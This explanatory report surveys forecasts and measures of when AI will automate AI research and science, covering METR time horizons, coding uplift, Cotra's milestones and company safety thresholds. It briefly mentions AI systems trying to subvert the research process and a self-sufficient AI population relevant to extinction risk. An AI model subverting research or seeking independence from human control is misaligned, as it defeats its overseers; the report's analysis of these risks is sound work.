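The AI Futures Project once called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Model, projects the horizon using effective compute rather than simply by date. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted upward for better algorithms. The model first estimates how much effective compute would produce the horizon that an Automated Coder needs. It then simulates how quickly effective compute will grow, given chip supply, the number of human researchers and the help they get from AI. Progress can therefore speed up before the Automated Coder arrives.

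The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed four months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, though no new measurement required the change. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace.

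In February, Thomas Kwa of METR published a model that gave a later date. METR (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It forecasts the near-complete automation of AI research, and Kwa's median for more than 99% automation was around 2032. In his model, the automated share of research rises gradually with effective compute, without a separate stage at which AI takes over coding. The dates are not directly comparable, because this milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder. Kwa's result suggests, though, that very large changes within a decade do not depend on the fuller model's most aggressive assumptions.

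### How much data the forecasts rest on

The AI Futures Model needs an estimate of how horizons rise with effective compute. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked whether public data could support such an estimate. He collected records up to August 12, 2026 on a selection of 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with downloadable weights.

| | Closed systems | Systems with downloadable weights |
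|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 27 | 35 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Only seven systems had both figures. No closed system released in 2026 was among them, because none had a public estimate of its training compute. Forecasters can fill the gap with their own estimates of what companies spend, as the AI Futures Project does, but the relationship they extrapolate then depends partly on those estimates.

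Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his records (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. That count probably overstates the amount of evidence, since 52 is what 26 systems with two horizons each would produce, and both of a system's horizons come from the same curve. If METR's tasks favor a certain kind of model, all 52 results will be off in the same direction. Nobody else runs a comparable long-term program to check METR's results against, and Costa does not blame METR for this reliance on its data.

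His most useful result for the April forecasts concerns the change from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1. For seven systems measured on both versions, each doubling on the old one corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Both versions use hours, so the difference comes from the tasks and the analysis. When METR changed versions, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is about what this difference would produce. Dividing the forecasters' old assumption of a 5.5-month doubling time by 1.2 gives 4.6 months.

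Switching versions could therefore explain much of the faster pace that Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted, even if AI progress did not speed up. They cited the new version as one reason, along with results from new models and a closer look at older ones. The new version has more long tasks and may well be more accurate, and if so, they were right to revise. The factor of 1.2 is based on seven systems and has a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so the effect could also be small.

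### Coding uplift

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. They also noted that disagreement over superexponential growth could lead to very different dates. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies.

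An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the benefit is the uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this excess doubles at regular intervals:

months to go = *d* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1))

Here *U* is the uplift today, *U*\* is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and *d* is the doubling time, in months, of the excess over 1x. Kokotajlo's median values were 2x today, 20x for an Automated Coder and five months per doubling. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

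| Uplift today | Uplift required | Months per doubling of the excess | Months to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 | 21 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 | 44 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 | 13 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 | 25 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 | 15 |

The required uplift affects the forecast much less than the required horizon did. In the full AI Futures Model it is 32x in the median case, a figure Kokotajlo thinks is somewhat too high, and using 32x instead of 20x adds less than four months. The main uncertainty is now today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and starting there more than doubles the time needed to reach the required uplift.

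An uplift of 1.04x is only 0.04 above 1x, so tiny differences near 1x have a large effect on the date. If the true value were 1.08x, the Automated Coder would arrive five months earlier, although no engineer could notice the difference between 4% and 8%. The method works best once AI's benefit is large enough to measure easily.

### Where the uplift figures come from

METR's first trial, in early 2025, suggests that people's own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. When 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI, they took about 19% longer to finish their tasks, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's next study found a speedup of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR considers this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they would have to do some of the work without it, and this recruitment problem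 gets worse as AI improves.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in an internal survey in April 2026, with a geometric mean of 4x. Kokotajlo's 2x lies between the survey and trial results. He also took into account a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI was speeding up AI research labor as a whole by 1.7x.

The surveys were also his main evidence for the doubling time. Staff estimates had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview, which staff were using by April, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

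The forecasters argue that this estimate holds even if staff exaggerate, as long as they do so to the same degree each time. If people always report three times the true excess, the growth from one survey to the next is still correct. But staff could exaggerate more in a survey taken while they are enthusiastic about a striking new model. The estimate is also sensitive to the starting figure. If staff had said 1.5x instead of 1.25x in the earlier survey, the doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of two.

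A 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff had informally reported by November allows a rough test of the method. The figure covers research labor, not only coding, but entering it as today's uplift predicts an Automated Coder in about four months. This is hard to believe while OpenAI's agents still fail most of their hardest coding tasks. Either the staff are exaggerating, or an Automated Coder needs far more than a 20x speedup, or Anthropic is a long way ahead of OpenAI.

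Experiments could narrow this down, but METR's November trial compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 and had no group working without AI. Its 1.8-fold speedup is therefore relative to Opus 4.6. Fable 5's speedup over working without AI would be 3.6x if Opus 4.6's was 2x on that task, but about 2x if Opus 4.6's was 1.1x. Opus 4.6's speedup can't be worked out from time horizons either. METR notes that converting a horizon into a speedup would take much richer data, such as recordings of engineers' screens.

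### Revenue of the leading AI company

The third method relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lifland and colleagues found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score, which was increasing by about 15 points a year. They expected revenue growth to slow soon and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year as their median.

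Each forecaster then guesses what a company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. Suppose, with invented figures, that revenue is $50 billion now and grows sixfold a year. It would reach $1 trillion in about 20 months and $3 trillion in about 27, so even a threefold disagreement about the threshold would move the date by only seven months. The difference is small because revenue is growing so fast. If revenue only doubled each year, the same disagreement would move the date by 19 months.

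Revenue is less exposed to flattering tests and wishful surveys because customers are spending their own money. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. But revenue measures deployment, while the Automated Coder is defined by what a company can do internally. A company might earn more without improving its models, by cutting prices or by shifting computing power from research to customers. It could also build an Automated Coder and keep it for its own engineers, and revenue would then lag behind.

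### How the forecasts moved in August and November

The August forecast combines the three methods, with the most weight on uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, since he chose the inputs before seeing the results. But all three methods use the same model of effective compute, and he relied on his own judgment for the uncertain inputs to each. Someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 may well find a 20-fold speedup and a trillion-dollar company plausible for that year without doing any calculation.

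In August, the medians moved only slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, forecasting with the group for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He lowered the probabilities it gave him for an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, a late arrival will not show that the forecasts were wrong.

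Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic undermined these forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, which would replace a company's human researchers and engineers, would arrive before 2029. The group has now moved its forecast to 2027, so the old medians for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, can hardly still hold.

Lifland and colleagues reached the new date partly by keeping only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2x in May, the date moved later, because the rise from 1.2x to 1.7x looked less steep than the acceleration in most of the runs they had first kept. Extending the trend in staff-reported uplift gave a date of mid-2028.

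Selecting runs this way is a reasonable use of new evidence if the model is sound and the world has followed one of its less likely paths. But even the most aggressive August forecast gave this result less than a 4% chance, which is also a sign that the model may be wrong. The forecasters looked for an error and reached no firm conclusion. If the error is in how the model converts better coding into faster research, the surviving runs could have the right speed in November for the wrong reasons, and the February 2027 date would deserve little trust.

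## Defining automated AI research by removing the people

The most direct way to test whether AI could replace a company's researchers would be to send the researchers home and see how much progress continued. Ajeya Cotra of METR bases a set of milestones on this thought experiment in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. For any field, she asks how far output would fall if everyone working in it stopped.

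In every major industry so far, removing all the people would cut output by 100%. Farmers have much better machines than they had in the year 1000, but if nobody did any farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve. Cotra guesses that losing the machines would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because production depends on both people and machines, so neither figure can be worked out from the other.

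### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A field reaches adequacy when machines can first keep producing something, however slowly, without people. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing all the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output, because they cost more than they contribute. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a computer alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner.

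In the invented figures below, people and AIs together produce 100 units.

| Stage | Output without the AIs | Output without the people |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 60 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 50 | 1 |
| Parity | 30 | 31 |
| Removing people costs under 25% | 15 | 76 |
| Supremacy | 5 | 101 |

People can still matter a great deal at parity. In the example, removing them reduces output by 69%, and removing the AIs reduces it by slightly more. The fourth row is a milestone that Cotra used in January 2026, before she defined parity. She counted AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She expects this to happen at about the same time as parity, which makes sense only if AI improves very quickly between the two milestones.

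Cotra expects supremacy to follow within a year of parity, because AI research would then effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. When she wrote, she doubted that AI research had reached adequacy, because agents left alone would probably get stuck within weeks. She expected adequacy in the next couple of years and parity a couple of years later. Counting from 2026, that puts adequacy around 2028, parity around 2030 and supremacy around 2031. She gave these estimates before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which led other forecasters to predict much earlier dates.

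She applies the same three milestones to AI production, meaning the chips, the factories and equipment that make them, and the power plants that run them. Reaching these milestones takes longer because AI has to master robotics, mining and manufacturing, and someone has to build enough robots. In her view, an AI that reached supremacy in AI production would beat people at practically any physical task with an objectively measurable result.

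A related milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, which could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In a January edition of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. This matters for extinction risk because AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also doom themselves. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she accepts that weaker versions of the milestone, such as how many people it takes to sustain a given number of AIs, may be more useful for policy.

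Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still built all the power plants, an AI that could build them might not survive alone. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects companies to automate the whole supply chain soon after AI becomes able to run it, and thinks anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about something important.

### Why adequacy could pass unnoticed

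Parity is easy to connect to the outcome, because an AI research field at parity already depends more on AI than on people. A forecaster who starts from RE-Bench instead has to estimate seven further gaps. But nobody can observe parity directly, because no company will dismiss its researchers to test for it, just as none will give up its engineers to test for an Automated Coder.

Adequacy would be especially easy to miss because AIs that could barely make progress alone would be far worse than the existing staff, so no company would hand its research over to them. Cotra imagines tens of thousands of agents writing "huge piles of horrendous slop code" that might, over years, advance the field a little. She thinks today's agents would probably fail, but she would not be totally shocked if they had already reached adequacy.

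The effect of removing the AIs is easier to study than the effect of removing the people. METR's randomized trials have had developers do some of their work without AI, and Cotra, in 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, calls for companies to run such trials on their own internal tools. Testing what happens without the people would require agents to run a research program alone for months. A shorter trial could show that agents get stuck quickly, but agents still working after three weeks might fail in the fourth month.

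### Ten predictions for 2026

Because the large milestones are hard to observe, Cotra also makes forecasts that she can check within a year. On January 14, 2026, she published ten in Planned Obsolescence, giving AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She scored them on August 13 in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

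| Area | Task with an 80% chance | August | Task with a 20% chance | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game | Not achieved |
| Event planning | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not achieved |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not achieved |
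| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably achieved | Make an excellent text adventure lasting ten hours, or a visual novel better than a named favorite | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Achieved | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Achieved "in spirit" |

Some of these were easy to score. Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, and several AI systems earned perfect scores at the Olympiad. The birthday party was harder. Fable judged that an AI had probably organized one without anyone documenting it, but Sol disagreed. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view, but added that agents might be capable of it if someone spent more time and money on the setup than a child's party would justify. As with Montezuma's Revenge, there may be no demonstration only because nobody has made the effort.

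She was much more confident about the wedding, because people would pay for an AI that could organize one and she expected to hear about the first. She blames agents' poor reliability and judgment, which would cause serious trouble in a long project involving caterers, photographers and other vendors.

Cotra first thought AI had clearly met the mathematics-paper criterion, since agents had answered more than a dozen open questions with proofs that a computer could check. Readers objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write a paper. The later Riemann proof also came without a conventional paper.

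Cotra judged AI to be well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and about on track in event planning and video. AI seemed to her to be reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at an even pace. AI had achieved three, or four including the mathematics paper, so by a simple count it was at most about a third ahead. Ten tasks are too few to distinguish these estimates, and the count ignores how easily AI passed each one.

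### Why the larger forecast did not move as much

If parity had been four years away and all progress turned out to be 40% faster, parity would be about 2.9 years away (4 ÷ 1.4). Cotra did not think she should adjust her forecasts of the extreme milestones this mechanically. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Running an AI company's research is much harder to specify, so success at Pokémon and Olympiad problems is weaker evidence about it.

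She also notes that people she respects told her in January that her predictions were probably too optimistic about AI's abilities. Her errors have not always gone in the same direction. A year earlier, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark she forecast and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

After rapid progress in software engineering, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* almost doubled its probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Part of the reasoning is that more useful AI speeds up later progress, so if an early milestone arrives sooner than expected, later ones can be forecast earlier by more than the time gained. This argument is sound for abilities that help with AI research, including many software tasks, but it gives no reason to change the forecast because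 of progress with video or birthday parties.

In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading company could do without its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. In August she still thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, might happen before the end of the year. With less than a month left, that looks very unlikely. METR has judged that even Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

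### The thresholds companies use

AI companies have their own definitions of automated research, which they use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy clarified that this means AI capabilities as a whole improving twice as fast, not researchers becoming twice as productive (Anthropic, 2026). Doubling overall progress is far more demanding, since Cotra estimates that it takes roughly a tenfold speedup in research labor. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 of the policy left the threshold unchanged.

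OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

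A rough calculation puts these on the same scale. Suppose each assistant adds as much labor as the researcher it helps, doubling research labor. If computing power for experiments matters as much as labor, algorithmic progress becomes √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. If algorithms account for half of all progress and the growth of computing power doesn't change, overall progress is (1.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.2 times as fast.

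| Threshold | Approximate speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | 1.2x |
| Anthropic | 2x |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5x |

A company could therefore pass OpenAI's High level long before approaching Anthropic's threshold. Of the three, only the superhuman research scientist might require AI to work without people.

Judging whether models have reached these thresholds has become harder as models have saturated the relevant tests. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out and required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

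Anthropic now relies partly on whether a model could substitute for its staff. It judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and that Mythos 5.1 remained well below them. It also checks whether capabilities are rising faster than their long-term trend and, if so, whether AI is the cause. According to the summary *RSP Evaluations*, Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the gain to human research. The later Mythos 5 had a record score but was still on the long-term trend, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki.

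Deciding whether people or AI caused an improvement is difficult when nearly every researcher uses AI. Comparing a model with the trend can also miss a gradual speedup from AI, because the trend line will become steeper as Anthropic adds new models to it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, which makes outside checks such as METR's valuable.

METR's November findings imply that AI produces an overall speedup of about 1.7x at Anthropic. That is much closer to the 2x threshold than the statements about substituting for staff would suggest. The estimate and the statements can both be true, because AI can greatly speed up people's work without being able to do it alone. But the estimate is uncertain, and METR's baseline may not match the 2018 to 2024 pace in the policy.

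Crossing the threshold has limited consequences. Under the company's earlier policy, crossing the entry-level threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the current policy commits the company, at its automated-research threshold, to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety plan.

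### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, though Fortune (2026) stresses that this was by the company's own metrics. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI's claim is credible under this definition, but its system might not have met a stricter one.

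The supporting data show a rapid change in how OpenAI's staff work. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents across the research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. One team had stopped holding help sessions for researchers after attendance declined.

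eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work people hand over to the agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as a day spent on a breakthrough, so the figure does not mean that the agents do three-quarters of the research.

OpenAI's success rates are more informative, although an AI system does the grading and the results leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success generally rose between January and July. But over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. By Cotra's definition, an intern who needs this much direction is below adequacy.

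Even the 2028 goal may not require adequacy. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as working "under human supervision", so OpenAI could meet the goal with a system that would stall without people. The date depends on how fast OpenAI chooses to go as well as on what its systems can do. In July and August, OpenAI paused some training and restricted its research environment after security incidents, and it has not ruled out slowing down again.

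### Measuring the work directly

Outsiders would learn more if companies regularly reported the same measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14. The easiest to collect include the number of researchers, the use of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computers instead of people. Others include how researchers divide their time, how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process.

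None of these measures would establish parity alone. A company could double its spending on chips without automating anything, and it could keep hiring after parity if people were still useful. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining them. For example, it would be worrying if a company relied on AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more errors in AI-produced research. They suggest that governments collect the commercially sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry.

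A different approach is to list everything AI researchers do and track how much of it AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) adapts the idea from O*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Epoch AI's list has more than 60 tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analyzing results, and communicating. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A 3 means AI does large parts under close direction, and a 4 means it does most of the task while a person supervises.

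OpenAI used these six groups to classify its agents' work. Work in all six grew between January and August, notably in technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. This pattern supports the view that AI is taking over the execution of research much faster than its direction. Output is an imperfect measure of importance, though, because a one-sentence decision to cancel a project may save months of work.

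A list also makes it possible to forecast the fraction of tasks that AI can do. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), that fraction *f* follows a curve that amounts to

*f* ÷ (1 − *f*) = (*E* ÷ *H*)^*v*

Here *E* is the effective compute of the best AI, *H* is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Going from half the tasks to 99% raises the left side from 1 to 99. This would take 99 times as much effective compute if *v* were 1, but only about 10 times as much if *v* were 2.

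Even 99% automation does not guarantee adequacy. If the last 1% includes something essential, such as noticing that a whole line of research has failed, removing the people could halt progress. Epoch AI also acknowledges that nobody knows which tasks AI must do before its progress becomes self-sustaining. Some tasks may be unnecessary. AI systems might not need to write summary memos for one another, for example, and they could make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

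Researchers broadly agree about the order in which AI research would be automated. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally completes whole research cycles alone. They disagreed about how soon this would happen, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

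Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That proportion probably overstates concern across the field, because Field and colleagues recruited partly through papers on self-improving AI and through personal contacts, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. A milestone could also pass unnoticed because companies may not release the systems that reach it. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view on deployment, half expected companies to keep their best research AIs internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was to avoid helping competitors.

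### Judging which research is worth doing

AI that worked without people would have to choose its own research. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and provide little evidence of how well AI can come up with research ideas or decide which to pursue.

There is some early evidence that AI systems can choose between research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score higher on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Researchers can check these predictions by running both experiments, but it is much harder to check whether a research goal is worth pursuing at all.

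Predicting a benchmark score also assumes that someone has already chosen the benchmark. Without people, AI agents would have to decide which problems matter and what counts as solving them.

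## Automating scientific research

AI research is unusual among the sciences because most of its experiments run on computers. Biologists and chemists also need materials, equipment and time for their experiments to run. AI could therefore automate its own development and still be far from automating science as a whole.

### Karnofsky's target: PASTA

In August 2021, the philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky proposed forecasting a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2021) defines PASTA as AI that could take over essentially all the work people do to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or a collection of specialists, such as one AI that writes papers, another that checks them for errors, and a third that allocates the work.

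He preferred this target to AGI because the debate over AGI carried "unnecessary baggage", and because something narrower would be enough to transform the world. An AI that did all of science but could not teach a class or run a shop would still qualify. The definition doesn't specify how much faster progress must become or how to test for it.

The argument that PASTA would greatly speed up technological change starts from a shortage of researchers. New technology depends on human ideas, and the human population grows slowly. AI researchers could copy themselves and run faster. They could also find cheaper ways to make more AI researchers, who would then find further savings. Karnofsky expects this loop to cause explosive progress even if the AIs are only as good as people at improving AI.

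Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As a hypothetical example, suppose a population of AI researchers takes 12 months to find efficiency gains that double its size.

| Research needed for each further doubling | Months for the first three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 12, 6, 3 | Growth explodes within 24 months |
| Twice as much as for the last | 12, 12, 12 | Growth stays exponential |
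| Three times as much as for the last | 12, 18, 27 | Growth slows down |

Physical delays limit the speed of progress too. If each doubling also requires a six-month experiment that nobody can shorten, it will take at least six months, however many researchers there are.

In *Weak point in “most important century”* (October 2021), Karnofsky identified full automation as the weakest point in his argument, because AI might automate only 99% of what scientific progress requires. If the remaining 1% took as long as before, progress could be at most 100 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. That would still be an enormous change, but the supply of human researchers would again limit progress.

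### The steps of research and what benchmarks test

A scientist has to choose a question, design a study, carry it out, interpret the results and persuade others. The benchmarks below all appear in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025).

| Step | Example of a benchmark | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No full test | Whether the answer would matter |
| Designing a study | ProtocolQA: questions about laboratory procedures | Whether the procedure works in practice |
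| Carrying it out | PaperBench: reproduce a paper's results in code | Physical work |
| Interpreting the results | BixBench: analyze biological data | Whether the experiment itself went wrong |
| Persuading others | No full test | Peer review, replication and regulatory approval |

Benchmarks cluster in the middle stages of research because scoring requires a right answer, which means someone has already chosen the question. Even a test of study design can be run without laboratory work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark for BioDiscoveryAgent, a system that selects genetic changes to test. The benchmark scores these selections against existing datasets, so the system is predicting the results of experiments that people have already done.

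Combining the steps of research makes the work harder. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, reports that leading agents scored below 20% on tests of replicating research on the scale of a whole paper. That figure predates the strongest current models.

### Epoch AI's projections for 2030

Epoch AI's report, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates the trends on science benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI took the record scores, rescaled them so that random guessing was 0 and a perfect score was 1, and fitted an S-shaped curve. It assumed that developers will keep increasing the computing power used for training at the recent rate, which would give the largest models of 2030 about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025.

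| Benchmark | Projected date of solution | Work that such scores would allow | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 2026 | Fix well-defined software problems | 80.9% at the end of 2025 |
| RE-Bench | 2027 | Complete hours-long research programming tasks | 1.13 at the end of 2025; Epoch AI counts 1.5 as solved |
| FrontierMath | 2027 at the earliest | Develop proof sketches and formalize proofs | 40.7% at the end of 2025 |
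| ProtocolQA, without multiple choice | By 2030 | Answer researchers' questions about laboratory procedures | No comparable 2026 score |

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) cites a post in which OpenAI explains why it no longer evaluates its models on SWE-bench Verified, so the software projection may never be tested reliably. The other scores were plausibly in line with the projections at the end of 2025.

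The predictions about work have been less accurate, because AI has done much more in mathematics than predicted. In 2025, Epoch AI expected AI to become an assistant that helped mathematicians with routine work. It thought AI might prove substantial results on its own before 2030, but it had no trend to extrapolate because AI had shown little progress at this. By October 2026, AI agents had solved several important open problems, including Navier–Stokes.

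Epoch AI had presented its projections as a minimum, so this doesn't refute them, but it does show that a benchmark trend can miss a more important ability than the one it tracks. FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can easily check, such as numbers, and its scores didn't indicate when AI would be able to write a new proof.

Epoch AI also predicted that AI assistants would make researchers at least 10% to 20% more productive in desk-based tasks, a range it took from trials of coding assistants that began in late 2023. METR's November assessment already implies a much larger overall speedup at Anthropic, 1.7-fold. But that estimate comes from one company in a field where AI can run most of the experiments itself, so it is weak evidence of how much AI would speed up chemistry or biology.

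### Astra's physics calculations

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, February 2025) found that AI could not solve most of its research-level problems. Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of $2.33 each.

Specialists contributed the problems, often by changing the conditions of a calculation they had recently published. One problem was to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a result about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime. The agent had to find the right paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. A researcher who co-wrote the original paper needed about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days before modern agents existed.

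Each agent worked alone for up to eight hours on most problems and succeeded if its answers matched a numerical key. Without web search, Astra still solved 46, which suggests it had memorized much of the physics literature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without web search, while the best open-weight model solved 27 with web search.

The agents attempted the full set only once in each condition. With 50 problems, a score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. Some contributors had also used AI to work out their solutions, so answers could have leaked into training data. Leaks are unlikely to explain the whole result, though. A model repeating leaked answers would have repeated the mistakes in them, but in several cases where Astra seemed wrong, the experts found mistakes in their own solutions and Astra's answer was right.

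This is strong evidence that AI can do the calculations in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues stress that a calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, found a good question to ask about it and turned that question into a solvable problem. In their experience, agents dwell on uninteresting details when they propose problems, and are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is still worth solving. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with agents having made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October.

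*PHYRD* (2026) comes a little closer to testing original work. It has 63 problems that ask an AI to derive published results and 43 that change the theoretical conditions and ask what follows. The AI's remaining failures include missing arguments as well as algebra mistakes. But the benchmark specifies which conditions to change, so it doesn't test whether an AI would think of an interesting change itself.

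### Novices in a biology laboratory

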